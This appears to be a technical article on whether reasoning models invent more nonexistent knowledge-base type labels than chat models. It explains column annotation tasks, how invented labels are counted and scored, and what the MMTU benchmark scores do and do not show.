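# Invented labels in knowledge-base annotation: do reasoning models hallucinate more than chat models?

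## Annotation tasks with a fixed set of labels, and the two kinds of model compared

A knowledge base is a structured store of facts in which each thing, type of thing and relation has a fixed identifier. Annotation means attaching those identifiers to data that lacks them, such as the columns of a spreadsheet or the names in a news article. Large language models now do much of this work. A model can choose the wrong identifier, and because it can write any string of characters, it can also invent one that the knowledge base does not contain.

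Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, while chat models answer directly. Xing, He and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models clearly outperform chat models overall on *MMTU*, a large benchmark of table tasks. That result does not show whether reasoning models invent more labels when they name a column's type, which depends on what counts as an invented label and which models are compared.

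### Knowledge bases and their types

Two knowledge bases dominate this literature. DBpedia holds data extracted from the many language editions of Wikipedia. Its ontology, the formal list of its classes (also called types) and properties, comes from specifications that contributors write by hand on a public wiki. The classes form a hierarchy in which each class is a special case of the one above it. Lake sits under BodyOfWater, then NaturalPlace, then Place, then Thing, the root. River is one level deeper than Lake because it sits under Stream, which sits under BodyOfWater.

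Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, is far broader and uses numbered identifiers instead of readable names. Its item for "lake" is Q23397, which DBpedia lists as equivalent to its own Lake class. Wikidata builds its hierarchy with the property P279, which means "subclass of". WikiDP's *body of water*, a third-party view of one Wikidata item, shows that the item has P279 links to two others.

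A task's label vocabulary is the finite set of labels that count as existing for that task. Wikidata has an entry for "ancient lake", which the third-party listing *lake* describes as a lake that has held water for more than a million years. DBpedia's Lake class has no subclasses. So "ancient lake" can be a real label in a Wikidata task and an invented one in a DBpedia task.

### Four annotation tasks

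A table might have two columns and no useful headers. The first column lists Superior, Victoria, Como, Tahoe and Ladoga, and the second lists St. Marys, White Nile, Adda, Truckee and Neva. A person who knows some geography would recognize five lakes and the rivers that drain them.

Column type annotation (CTA) means naming the type that the values in a column share. Here the types are Lake and River. *Column Type Annotation using ChatGPT* (Korini and Bizer, 2023) lists its uses as data search, knowledge-base completion, and data integration in data lakes, which are large stores of tables from many sources. With the type attached, someone looking for tables about lakes can find this one even if its header is only "Name".

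Column property annotation (CPA) means naming the property that relates two columns. DBpedia's outflow property, which links bodies of water to rivers, fits a column of lakes paired with a column of the rivers that flow out of them. Each row then becomes a fact that could be added to a knowledge base, such as "Lake Ladoga has the outflow Neva."

Cell entity annotation (CEA) means identifying the particular entity that a cell refers to. "Como" is also a city and "Victoria" can refer to many things, so choosing the right entity depends on the neighbouring cells. Linking cells to entities lets software join tables that spell the same name differently and add further facts about each row.

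SemTab, an annual competition for systems that do this work, has run since 2019. *Results of SemTab 2025*, by Hassanzadeh, Cremaschi and colleagues, sets out the answer formats. A CTA answer gives a file, a column and a type identifier. A CPA answer gives a file, two columns and a property. A CEA answer gives a file, a row, a column and an entity, such as Q3576864. The competition's cell-annotation track began with about 870 Wikipedia tables and 84,907 annotated cells.

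The competition also allows two answers that don't name a match. In CEA, a system can mark a cell NIL to claim that the knowledge base has no matching entity. In a separate track on computer-security tables, a system with low confidence can abstain by replying "I do not know", which makes no claim about the knowledge base.

Entity typing is the counterpart of CTA for running text. Given the sentence "The ferry crosses Como twice a day", the task is to assign the type Lake to the name "Como". Programs that extract facts from documents or answer questions use such types to distinguish things that share a name.

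All four tasks have the same formal structure. In *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025) define CTA as a function *f* that maps each column *c* to a label ℓ in a finite set *L*. But a language model produces text, and ordinary text generation doesn't restrict that text to *L*. Invented labels are the outputs outside *L*.

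### The lake column, answered five ways

Suppose a model has to give the DBpedia type of the first column. A competent-looking system might return any of the following answers.

| Answer | Status in the DBpedia ontology | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | Exists, and no narrower class fits | Correct |
| dbo:lake | The Lake class, with a common prefix and a lower-case "l" | Correct type in the wrong format |
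| BodyOfWater | Exists, one level above Lake | Valid but too general |
| River | Exists, under Stream | Valid but wrong |
| FreshwaterLake | No such class | Invented label |

BodyOfWater, NaturalPlace and Place are all true of every lake in the column. Thing is also true, but too general to be useful. Some scoring schemes give partial credit for an ancestor of the correct type. Under a scheme that accepts only the most specific type, BodyOfWater is a wrong valid label, meaning an output that exists in the vocabulary but is not the correct answer. River, Bay and Ocean are wrong valid labels under any scheme.

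FreshwaterLake is wrong only because DBpedia has no such class. It is a more plausible label because all five lakes hold fresh water, the name follows DBpedia's convention of running capitalised words together, and it looks more informative than Lake. DBpedia also has no class called GlacialLake, Reservoir, Lagoon or Pond.

Another answer, LakeBodyOfWater, is hard to classify. DBpedia's own ontology has no class of that name, but it lists LakeBodyOfWater as the equivalent of Lake in schema.org, a vocabulary that website owners use to mark up their pages. A strict count would treat the label as invented because the task called for DBpedia classes, while a lenient one would treat it as the right type from the wrong vocabulary. Either count is reasonable, which is a reason to distrust any rate of invented labels reported without its counting rule.

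When labels are numbers rather than names, a memory error is more likely to produce a wrong but valid label than it otherwise would be. A model that misremembers the name of a DBpedia class will often produce a name that does not exist. A model that gets one digit of a Wikidata number wrong may well produce the identifier of another real item, because Wikidata has assigned so many of the numbers. An evaluator would record the first error as an invented label and the second as a wrong valid label, even though the underlying lapse of memory could be the same.

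### What "hallucination" refers to

Researchers use "hallucination" for several failures. Often it means a false statement about a real thing, such as the claim that Lake Como drains into the Rhine. It can also mean a statement that departs from a document the model was supposed to follow, as when a summary contains a detail that isn't in the article. And it can mean a reference to something that does not exist, such as an invented court case, software package or DBpedia class. The column-typing literature also uses the word loosely. Meng and colleagues apply it to outputs that are "inaccurate or irrelevant", which would cover both River and FreshwaterLake.

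That looseness obscures the difference between choosing the wrong label and inventing one. A model that labels Lake Superior as River is using a valid label incorrectly, while FreshwaterLake describes the lake accurately but isn't in the class list. A model could make either error without the other, since knowing about lakes is separate from knowing which labels are allowed.

Most research on hallucination measures false statements about real things. Findings on whether reasoning models make more or fewer of these errors are relevant to invented labels only if the two kinds of error share a cause, which requires separate evidence.

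### Open recall and listed labels

An evaluator can ask a model about the lake column in two ways. In open recall, the prompt names the vocabulary but does not list its labels, as in "Give the DBpedia type of this column". With listed labels, the prompt includes the permitted answers and the model has to choose among them.

Korini and Bizer gave an early version of ChatGPT the first five values of a column and a list of 32 labels drawn from schema.org types, and allowed it to answer "I don't know". They describe three possible replies: a label from the list, a word not on the list, or "I don't know". Words not on the list occurred often enough that Korini and Bizer compiled a dictionary of 27 synonyms and counted those as correct. For example, they counted "Check-in Time" as Time and "Amenities" as LocationFeatureSpecification.

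When the prompt lists every allowed label, an off-list answer is a failure to follow instructions and doesn't show whether the model had learned the vocabulary. With one column per prompt, Korini and Bizer's simplest wording produced an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 46%. Adding step-by-step instructions and putting standing instructions and the user's request in separate chat messages raised it to about 79%. Both prompts included the list of types, so better memory of the vocabulary cannot explain the gain.

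When a model is given a list of labels, many of its errors are wrong choices from that list, not invented labels. Meng and colleagues gave ArcheType, a column-typing system built on a language model, the single value "on-schedule" in two prompts that differed only in wording and layout. It answered Status Type to one prompt and Date to the other, and both labels were on the list.

Open recall tests memory of the vocabulary, and general knowledge of English is a poor substitute for it. DBpedia's class for vehicles is MeanOfTransportation, without the "s" that an English speaker would expect after "Mean". Its classes for films and film festivals are Film and FilmFestival, but its class for film directors is MovieDirector. A model that reasonably infers FilmDirector from Film has therefore invented a label. DBpedia also has both an Infrastructure class and a misspelt Infrastucture class, with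 electrical substations beneath the misspelt one, so a model that corrects the spelling names a different class.

Some prompts fit neither description. Meng and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for "the semantic type" of a column containing Canada, Brazil and Japan but names no vocabulary. Because nothing fixes which labels exist, the reply "country" cannot count as an invented label unless someone later compares it with a particular list and doesn't find it there.

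If reasoning models used labels outside a supplied list more often than chat models did, that would be a finding about how well they follow instructions. Only a higher rate of invented labels when no list is supplied would suggest that they fill gaps in their recall of the vocabulary with plausible names.

### How reasoning models and chat models differ

Developers start both kinds of model by training a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most of a model's information about DBpedia comes from pages and data files in this text that mention DBpedia's classes. To make a chat model, developers then train the network further on examples of good answers to instructions, and usually on human or automated judgements of which of two answers is better.

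A reasoning model goes through a further training stage, usually reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, each with a long chain of thought, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to correct answers. The problems come largely from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Some smaller reasoning models instead learn by imitating chains of thought that a stronger model wrote.

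A chat model given the lake column may begin its reply with "Lake", while a reasoning model may first write hundreds or thousands of tokens in which it lists candidates, compares them and perhaps switches from one to another. Many reasoning models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how long this continues. The extra text adds to the cost. In Xing and colleagues' tests, a question cost about 1.7 US cents with the reasoning model GPT-5 and about 0.5 cents with GPT-5-Chat. Reasoning does not give the model access to DBpedia, so without a search tool, either kind of model must rely on what it learned in training.

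Reasoning models do better than chat models on most table tasks. Across the 25 tasks in MMTU, the best reasoning models beat the best chat models by more than ten percentage points. Xing and colleagues attribute this to stronger coding and the ability to break large table problems into smaller ones. Recalling a class name leaves little to break down, so the advantage may be smaller in column typing.

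### Why matched pairs matter

A matched pair, meaning a reasoning version and a chat version of the same model or family, removes many of the differences in size, age, training data and developer found between two models picked at random. In the overall MMTU scores, the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B scored 0.473 with thinking on and 0.353 with it off. The chat model GPT-4o scored 0.507, so comparing only GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B with thinking on might wrongly suggest that reasoning hurts performance.

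| Pair (reasoning / chat) | Reasoning | Chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on / off | 0.506 | 0.379 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on / off | 0.473 | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| GPT-5 / GPT-5-Chat | 0.696 | 0.577 | 0.119 |
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 0.579 | 0.555 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-235B, Thinking / Instruct | 0.529 | 0.524 | 0.005 |

These scores cover all the tasks together, so they don't directly measure invented labels. The apparent effect of reasoning ranges from large to negligible depending on the pair of models. For the largest Qwen3 model, the difference is within the margin of 0.01 that Xing and colleagues give for each score.

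Some pairs are also more closely matched than others. Qwen3-32B uses the same weights with thinking on or off. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model but had different later training. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Chat share a name and a developer, but outsiders cannot check what else they have in common.

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off gives the closest match, but not necessarily the best test, because it can miss effects of reasoning training. Switching thinking off removes the chain of thought but leaves the effects of that training in the weights. If the training made the model more likely to guess, it might still do so with thinking off. A comparison of separately trained reasoning and chat models from the same family would capture this effect, but also every other difference in their training.

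## How invented labels are detected and counted

Benchmark scripts usually check only whether an answer equals the correct one, so River and FreshwaterLake both count as wrong for the lake column. To distinguish an existing label from an invented one, an evaluator needs a copy of the label vocabulary and a rule for what counts as a match.

### Sorting the answers

The evaluator puts each reply through the following steps.

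1. Extract the label from the reply. Korini and Bizer asked for a fixed layout to make this easier. In the rare cases where ChatGPT replied in full sentences anyway, they took the text inside the quotation marks.
2. Normalise the label by removing differences that don't matter: capital letters, plurals, prefixes such as "dbo:", redirects (entries that only forward to another entry) and known synonyms.
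3. Look up the result in a dated copy of the vocabulary. If it isn't there, the label is invented.
4. If it is there, compare it with the correct answer. It is either correct or a wrong valid label.
5. Sort the replies that yielded no label. If the model declined to answer, it abstained. If the script could not find a label, the reply is unparseable.

Labels are harder to extract from the output of reasoning models. A script that searches the whole output for class names may pick up a class, such as River, that the model considered and rejected, so the script should read only the final answer. Length limits can also distort the count. In *Secu-Table*, a set of computer-security tables, Jiomekong, Bikim and colleagues (2025) capped the replies of two small open models at 512 new tokens. A reasoning model can use that many before it reaches an answer. Its replies would then be unparseable more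 often, and its rate of invention would look lower than it is, because a reply that stops early contains no label to look up.

The lookup in step 3 doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Jiomekong and colleagues found too few Wikidata matches for their tables to produce reliable column types from Wikidata. An evaluator could still count the invented Wikidata labels on those columns, but not the labels that exist in Wikidata and are wrong for the column.

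### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a model replies about *N* columns. *C* of the replies are correct, *W* are wrong valid labels, *I* are invented labels, and *A* are abstentions or unparseable replies. Three rates describe the result:

- the invented-label rate, *h* = *I* / *N*
- the abstention rate, *a* = *A* / *N*, which includes unparseable replies
- the accuracy among valid labels, *p* = *C* / (*C* + *W*)

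Valid labels make up a share 1 − *h* − *a* of all replies, and a share *p* of those are correct. Overall accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = *C* / *N* = (1 − *h* − *a*) × *p*

Two imaginary models that never abstain show how much this product can hide. Each labels the same 2,000 columns.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented labels | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong valid labels | 658 | 1,159 |
| Correct labels | 742 | 741 |
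| Invented-label rate *h* | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy among valid labels *p* | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.371 | 0.3705 |

Model A invents six times as many labels as Model B, but their scores are nearly identical. If a model never abstains, an accuracy of 0.37 is compatible with any invented-label rate from 0 to 0.63.

A difference in accuracy also doesn't show whether a reasoning model invents more labels. Suppose a chat model scores 0.42 and its reasoning counterpart 0.37. If *p* is 0.50 for both, the chat model invents labels at a rate of 0.16 and the reasoning model at a rate of 0.26. But if both invent labels at a rate of 0.16, *p* is 0.50 for the chat model and 0.44 for the reasoning model. In the second case, reasoning made the model worse at choosing among real types but didn't change how often it invented labels.

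Both *h* and *p* can make a model look better than it is. A model that invents labels mainly on hard columns leaves the easier ones in the denominator of *p*. And *h* falls when a model abstains more, even if the labels it does give are no better. For example, if a model has an *h* of 0.10 and abstains on half the columns, one in five of the labels it gives is invented. The share of invented labels among labels given, *h* / (1 − *a*), corrects for abstention.

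### Exact and loose matching

Korini and Bizer published one of the few counts of labels outside a vocabulary. Their prompts listed the permitted labels, so the count doesn't test memory, but it shows how much the matching rule matters. Without worked examples in the prompts, an average of 27 out of 250 answers did not exactly match a permitted label, and the synonym dictionary mapped 4 of them to one. With worked examples, 12 answers did not match, and the dictionary mapped 6 of them.

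| Prompt | Off-list answers, exact matching | Off-list answers, after synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| With worked examples | 4.8% | 2.4% |

Leaving out the examples roughly doubles the off-list rate under exact matching and nearly quadruples it after synonyms are accounted for. So the matching rule can change the relative difference between two rates as well as the rates themselves. The sample is also small, at 250 columns, so a rate near 11% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

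Korini and Bizer collected their synonyms from several test runs of ChatGPT, which is reasonable for a study of one model. In a comparison of two, a synonym dictionary drawn from one model's replies would cover that model's usual wording but not the other's, so the evaluator should collect synonyms from both or fix the dictionary in advance.

Many column-typing systems also repair off-list answers automatically. *ArcheType* (2023), which introduced the system of that name, calls this label remapping and describes several methods. One looks for a permitted label inside the answer, or the answer inside a permitted label, and takes the longest match. Another converts the answer and the permitted labels into numerical representations of their meaning and picks the closest label. A third queries the model again with different settings until it gets a permitted label or reaches a fixed number of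 tries.

These repairs make sense for someone who wants a usable annotation. *ArcheType* argues that throwing away every inexact answer underrates models, because the best guess often has an obvious counterpart on the list. For someone counting inventions, though, each repair destroys the evidence:

- Under the first method, FreshwaterLake contains Lake, so it becomes a correct answer. FilmDirector contains Film, so a made-up class for people can turn into a real class for movies.
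- The second method always returns a permitted label, which makes the invented-label rate zero whatever the model wrote.
- The third replaces an invented first answer with a later valid one.

The evaluator therefore has to count before any repair takes place.

Even mild spelling correction can confuse two real classes. A rule that allows a one-letter difference would accept MeansOfTransportation for DBpedia's MeanOfTransportation, which seems fair. But the same rule cannot distinguish Infrastructure from the misspelt Infrastucture, and both are real classes. Checking for an exact match first, and correcting the spelling only if there is none, avoids this problem.

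*SemTab 2019* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2020) describes a scoring comparison that ignores capitalization and accepts any of several equivalent entries, such as a DBpedia page and its redirect. It also lists the low quality of DBpedia's redirects among the problems of that year's competition. In 2022, SemTab told entrants to write Wikidata identifiers with the entity prefix, not the web page prefix. A script that compares full addresses would reject the right identifier under the wrong prefix, and a careless evaluator might then count it as an invented label.

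### Which copy of the vocabulary

Knowledge bases change, so the lookup must specify which version it uses. SemTab's 2022 edition used a 2016 version of DBpedia for some tasks and a 2022 version for another. The current edition, still open to entrants in 2026, uses a copy of Wikidata from July 2024. A real item added to Wikidata in 2025 would fail a lookup in that copy. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues list the failure to state the version as one of the minor faults of the 2019 competition.

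A language model may produce labels from older or newer versions of an ontology than the one used for checking, because its training text mixes documents from many years. For example, it may produce a class that DBpedia's editors have since removed. Checking each failed label against copies of the ontology from different dates would let an evaluator report obsolete labels separately from those that never existed.

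The correct answers also need to be checked against the vocabulary copy, because the accuracy formula assumes that it contains every correct label. If the benchmark's answers come from one version of the vocabulary and the lookup uses another, a model can give the expected answer and still have it counted as invented.

### Credit for ancestor types

The 2019 competition allowed a system to submit several types for one column and scored them with partial credit. A "perfect" annotation is the most specific correct type. An "okay" annotation is one of its ancestors, apart from very general classes such as Thing. Everything else is wrong. The main score was the Average Hierarchical score (AH), with the Average Perfect score (AP) as a secondary measure:

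AH = (perfect + 0.5 × okay − wrong) / number of target columns

AP = perfect / (perfect + okay + wrong)

For the lake column on its own, the scores would be as follows.

| Submission | AH | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | 1 | 1 |
| Lake, BodyOfWater, NaturalPlace and Place | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| BodyOfWater | 0.5 | 0 |
| No answer | 0 | Undefined |
| River | −1 | 0 |
| FreshwaterLake | −1 | 0 |

A system could score above 1 on AH by listing ancestors alongside the right answer. Thawani, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Entity linking to knowledge graphs to infer column types and properties*, report a score of 1.099 for their entry. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues concede that participants found AH hard to interpret because it has no clear upper bound.

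SemTab's *Column-Type Annotation (CTA) Challenge* kept these scores for DBpedia in 2020 but introduced a different scheme for Wikidata. A system could submit only one type per column. An ancestor *d* levels above the perfect type earned 0.8 to the power *d*, up to five levels, so a parent earned 0.8 and a grandparent 0.64. A descendant earned 0.7 to the power *d*, up to three levels. Any other answer earned nothing. An invented label has no position in the hierarchy, so it could not earn partial credit however well it described the column.

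Partial credit doesn't affect the invented-label rate, since BodyOfWater is an existing label whether or not it earns half a point. It does change *p*, sometimes by a lot. A model that answered Place for every column of lakes or rivers would never invent a label, but it would score 0 under strict scoring and 0.5 under AH. A low invented-label rate can come from vague answers, so *h* should be reported with a strictly scored *p*.

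### When a guess pays

For cell entities and column properties, SemTab has used precision, recall and F1 since 2019:

precision = correct annotations / submitted annotations

recall = correct annotations / annotations in the answer key

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 2025 competition used these measures on all its tasks, including column typing. In the sorting procedure, an answer of NIL (no matching entity) is either correct or valid but wrong, while "I do not know" counts as an abstention.

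Suppose ten cells contain the names of lakes. Eight of the lakes are in Wikidata, and the answer key marks the other two NIL because they are not. A system identifies five of the eight correctly and is unsure about the remaining five cells. If it guesses an entity for each of those, it will get the two missing lakes wrong. Suppose it gets one of the other three right.

| Treatment of the five uncertain cells | Submitted | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
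|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess an entity for each | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reply "I do not know" to each | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Mark each one NIL | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Marking everything NIL does best here, even though that label is wrong for three real lakes that are in Wikidata. NIL can be a guess like any other label, and guessing it works well when missing entities are common.

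The figures for "I do not know" assume that the scoring script leaves those replies out of the submitted total. If the script included them, precision and F1 would both drop to 0.50, and abstaining would score lower than guessing. SemTab's *About the Challenge* page for 2025 invited entrants to report how well their models decide when to abstain, in addition to the three standard scores, but gave no formula for measuring this.

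One more guess raises the expected F1 if its probability of being correct is greater than half the current F1. F1 equals 2*C* / (*S* + *T*), where *C* is the number of correct answers, *S* the number of submitted answers and *T* the number of answers in the key. A guess adds 1 to *S* and, with probability *q*, 1 to *C*, so the expected F1 rises if *q* is greater than *C* / (*S* + *T*). In the example, the abstaining system has an F1 of 0.67, so more than a third of the guesses must be right to raise it, and one in five is too few.

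Weak systems therefore have more reason to guess than strong ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that a 2025 entrant, Kepler-aSI, had a precision of 0.403 and a recall of 0.157, which means it answered only about 39% of the cells. Its F1 was 0.226, so any further guess with more than an 11% chance of being right would have raised its expected F1. Under AH, which deducts a full point for a wrong type, the chance would have to exceed 50%. Under plain accuracy or recall, a guess can never lower the score.

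None of these measures penalises an invented label more than a valid but incorrect one, so tuning a system to maximise them does not specifically discourage invented labels.

### Lookup or a model grader

Some evaluators ask another language model to judge the answers instead. This suits open-ended tasks such as summarising a table, which can have more than one correct answer. Xing and colleagues left such tasks out of MMTU because they might need a model to grade them. Column typing doesn't need one, because its vocabulary is finite and a script can search it for each label.

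*OAEI-LLM-T* (Qiang, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) collects the errors of ten language models in ontology matching, the task of finding entries in two ontologies that mean the same thing. When a model matched an entry to the wrong counterpart, GPT-4o classified the wrong label as irrelevant to the intended one, relevant to it, a broader class or a narrower class. GPT-4o saw the two labels and a description of the domain, such as "research conference". It did not see the ontology and had no option for a label that doesn't exist, so it could miss invented labels.

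If an evaluator used the same prompt on the lake column, the invented label FreshwaterLake would fit under "narrower class", along with any real subclass. Qiang and colleagues may not have needed a fifth option for invented labels in their own task. They say an entry can have at most *n* − 1 wrong matches, where *n* is the number of entries in the other ontology, which assumes that every answer names a real entry. That assumption may not hold in open recall. Qiang and colleagues also say that they cannot guarantee an unbiased grader.

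GPT-4o judged that most of the wrong matches in their anatomy data were related to the right answer in some way and that very few were irrelevant. If invented labels are similarly close to the truth, they are the errors a grader is most likely to accept, especially if the grader has the same gaps in its knowledge of DBpedia as the model it grades. This could also distort a comparison between reasoning and chat models, because a grader would miss more of the reasoning models' inventions if those were more plausible.

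A grader can still help with normalisation. It might suggest that "Amenities" means LocationFeatureSpecification, and a script can then confirm that this entry exists. But the script checks only the suggested entry, so the evaluator has to decide whether the original wording was close enough to count as a match.

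## What the MMTU benchmark found about column types

The suggestion that reasoning models invent more type names than chat models comes from one sentence in an appendix to the MMTU paper (Xing et al., NeurIPS 2025). The paper includes no count of invented labels. Its accuracy scores on column typing lend the suggestion some support, but that support comes from a single chat model, GPT-4o. The reasoning models did better on the two related annotation tasks.

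### How MMTU tests column typing

Xing and colleagues built the benchmark by searching two decades of research on databases, programming languages and the web for tasks that experts perform on real tables. They kept those with a single correct answer that people had labelled by hand. The 25 tasks draw on 52 existing datasets and fall into ten categories, such as cleaning data, joining tables and writing database queries. Every question consists of an instruction, one or more tables and a correct answer.

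MMTU's KB mapping category contains column type annotation (CTA), column property annotation (CPA) and cell entity annotation (CEA). The first version of the benchmark had 1,000 questions for each task, all from SemTab 2019, with DBpedia entries as the answers. As Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues note, the column names in such tables are often missing or ambiguous, so a model may have only the cell values to work from.

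Xing and colleagues score all three tasks by accuracy. This is simpler than SemTab's 2019 rule for column types, which gave partial credit and deducted points.

CTA tests a model's memory of DBpedia only if the prompts don't list the permitted types, and the lengths of the questions suggest that they don't. The shortest CTA question, including its table, is 274 tokens, too short to name DBpedia's several hundred classes. The shortest CEA question is about as long, at 263 tokens, and it cannot list DBpedia's millions of entities. CTA and CPA questions also have nearly the same lengths throughout, with medians of about 1,350 and 1,420 tokens. CTA questions would probably be noticeably longer if they included a long list of types.

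CTA in MMTU is almost certainly an open-recall task, in which a model can invent a type because it doesn't remember the real one. A list of three or four candidates could still fit, but Xing and colleagues describe their answer format as open-ended and contrast it with the multiple-choice format of other benchmarks.

### The claim about invented type names

In the appendix, Xing and colleagues write that reasoning models outperform chat models in many cases, but chat models are better on "knowledge-centric tasks like CTA". They attribute this to reasoning models' tendency to hallucinate, for example by giving type names that do not exist in knowledge bases.

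Readers can use the published scores to check whether chat models are more accurate on CTA, but not whether hallucination explains any difference, because accuracy counts an invented type and a badly chosen real one as the same error. Checking that explanation would require the number of types each model invented, the rule for matching names and the version of DBpedia, none of which accompanies the claim.

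Xing and colleagues report in the main text that models sometimes create knowledge-base references that do not exist. But their example is from CEA, a task on which the reasoning models scored higher than the chat models, and they don't say which kind of model made the error.

The sentence about CTA is word for word the same in both versions of the paper, although most of the models changed. In the earlier version, the scores beside it were for the chat models GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The later version focuses on GPT-5, GPT-5-Chat, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's CTA score was 0.376 in the earlier version and 0.371 in the later one.

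### The scores behind the claim

These are the earlier version's scores on the three KB-mapping tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o (chat) | Llama-3.3-70B (chat) | o4-mini (reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTA | 0.463 | 0.347 | 0.367 | 0.376 |
| CPA | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.315 | 0.351 |
| CEA | about 0.67 | 0.610 | 0.705 | 0.738 |
| Average of the three | about 0.46 | 0.402 | 0.462 | 0.488 |

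GPT-4o has the best CTA score by a wide margin, and the other chat model, Llama-3.3-70B, has the worst. On average, the two chat models score 3.4 percentage points higher on CTA than the two reasoning models, but without GPT-4o the reasoning models would lead.

Some of these gaps could be chance. An accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of GPT-4o's CTA score is √(0.463 × 0.537 / 1,000), or about 0.016. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, about three percentage points either way. A difference between two models has a larger margin because both scores are uncertain. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on CTA, this is about 0.022, which gives a margin of 4.3 points. The margin for the other comparisons is also about four points.

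| Reasoning score minus chat score, in points | CTA | CPA | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini minus GPT-4o | −9.6 | +7.3 | about +3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 minus GPT-4o | −8.7 | +10.9 | about +6 |
| o4-mini minus Llama-3.3-70B | +2.0 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 minus Llama-3.3-70B | +2.9 | +10.2 | +12.8 |

The reasoning model leads in ten of these twelve comparisons. GPT-4o leads in the other two, both on CTA, by about twice the margin of error, so sampling error is unlikely to explain those results. The reasoning models' small CTA leads over Llama-3.3-70B are within the margin of error.

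The margins are approximate. All four models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard, so a difference between two models is more reliable than the formula implies. But a model that misremembers the name of one common class will fail on every column of that type, so 1,000 columns test memory of the vocabulary less precisely than 1,000 independent questions would.

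The CPA scores are the hardest to reconcile with the claim, because both reasoning models beat both chat models by at least 6.6 points. DBpedia has several times as many properties as classes, so models have more names to remember and more chances to invent one. If reasoning models invented plausible names more often than chat models when their memory failed, and this was enough to lower their accuracy on types, we would expect a similar effect on properties. The reasoning models may still have invented more property names and made up for it by choosing better among the real ones, but accuracy alone can't show whether they did.

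Another MMTU task, semantic transformation, tests knowledge without a fixed vocabulary of labels. A model sees a few examples of a relation, such as countries with their capitals, and fills in the rest. The chat models GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.627 and 0.613, and the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.652 and 0.653. With only 131 questions, these differences are too small to rank the models, but the scores give no sign that chat models are better at recalling facts in general.

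### How much invention the gap would require

If invented labels accounted for all of GPT-4o's CTA lead over DeepSeek-R1, the two models would be equally accurate when they gave a real type. DeepSeek-R1 would score lower only because it gave fewer real types.

If neither model abstains, their shares of real types have the same ratio as their scores, so DeepSeek-R1's share would be about 81% of GPT-4o's (0.376 / 0.463). If GPT-4o never invented a type, DeepSeek-R1 would have to invent one for about 19% of columns. If instead every real type that either model gave were correct, GPT-4o would invent types for 54% of columns and DeepSeek-R1 for 62%. So the difference in their invented-label rates would be between about 9 and 19 percentage points.

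A difference that large should be visible in a few hundred answers. A smaller difference could still exist, but then part of GPT-4o's lead would have some other cause, such as better choices among real types.

Differences in model size and training data may also have affected the earlier scores. GPT-4o and o4-mini both come from OpenAI, but o4-mini belongs to its line of smaller models, and smaller models generally store fewer facts. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o come from different developers and had different training data. No two of the four models differ only in reasoning, so the scores don't isolate its effect.

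### What the leaderboard adds

The *MMTU leaderboard*, MMTU-Benchmark's public ranking, includes four matched pairs. It gives each model one KB-mapping score, which averages CTA, CPA and CEA, with no separate score for CTA. The reasoning version has the higher score in every pair.

| Pair (reasoning / chat) | Reasoning | Chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 / GPT-5-Chat | 0.612 | 0.543 | 0.069 |
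| Qwen3-235B, Thinking / Instruct | 0.476 | 0.413 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on / off | 0.358 | 0.282 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on / off | 0.356 | 0.299 | 0.057 |

With nearly 900 questions per task, the margin of error for each difference is under three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the four. The two smaller Qwen3 models give the closest comparison because each uses the same weights with and without thinking. Thinking before answering clearly improved their results on the three tasks combined.

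That still doesn't explain the CTA results. In the earlier scores, DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o by nearly three points on the three-task average but trailed it by 8.7 points on CTA. o4-mini had almost the same average as GPT-4o but trailed it by 9.6 points on CTA.

GPT-5 leads GPT-5-Chat by 0.069 on the average of the three tasks, or 0.207 in total. If the two models tied on CTA, GPT-5 would have to lead by an average of 0.104 on CPA and CEA. If GPT-5-Chat led on CTA by 0.087, as GPT-4o did over DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 would need an average lead of 0.147 on the other two.

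| Pair | Average lead needed on CPA and CEA if CTA is tied | Average lead needed if the chat model leads CTA by 0.087 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.104 | 0.147 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.095 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.114 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.086 | 0.129 |

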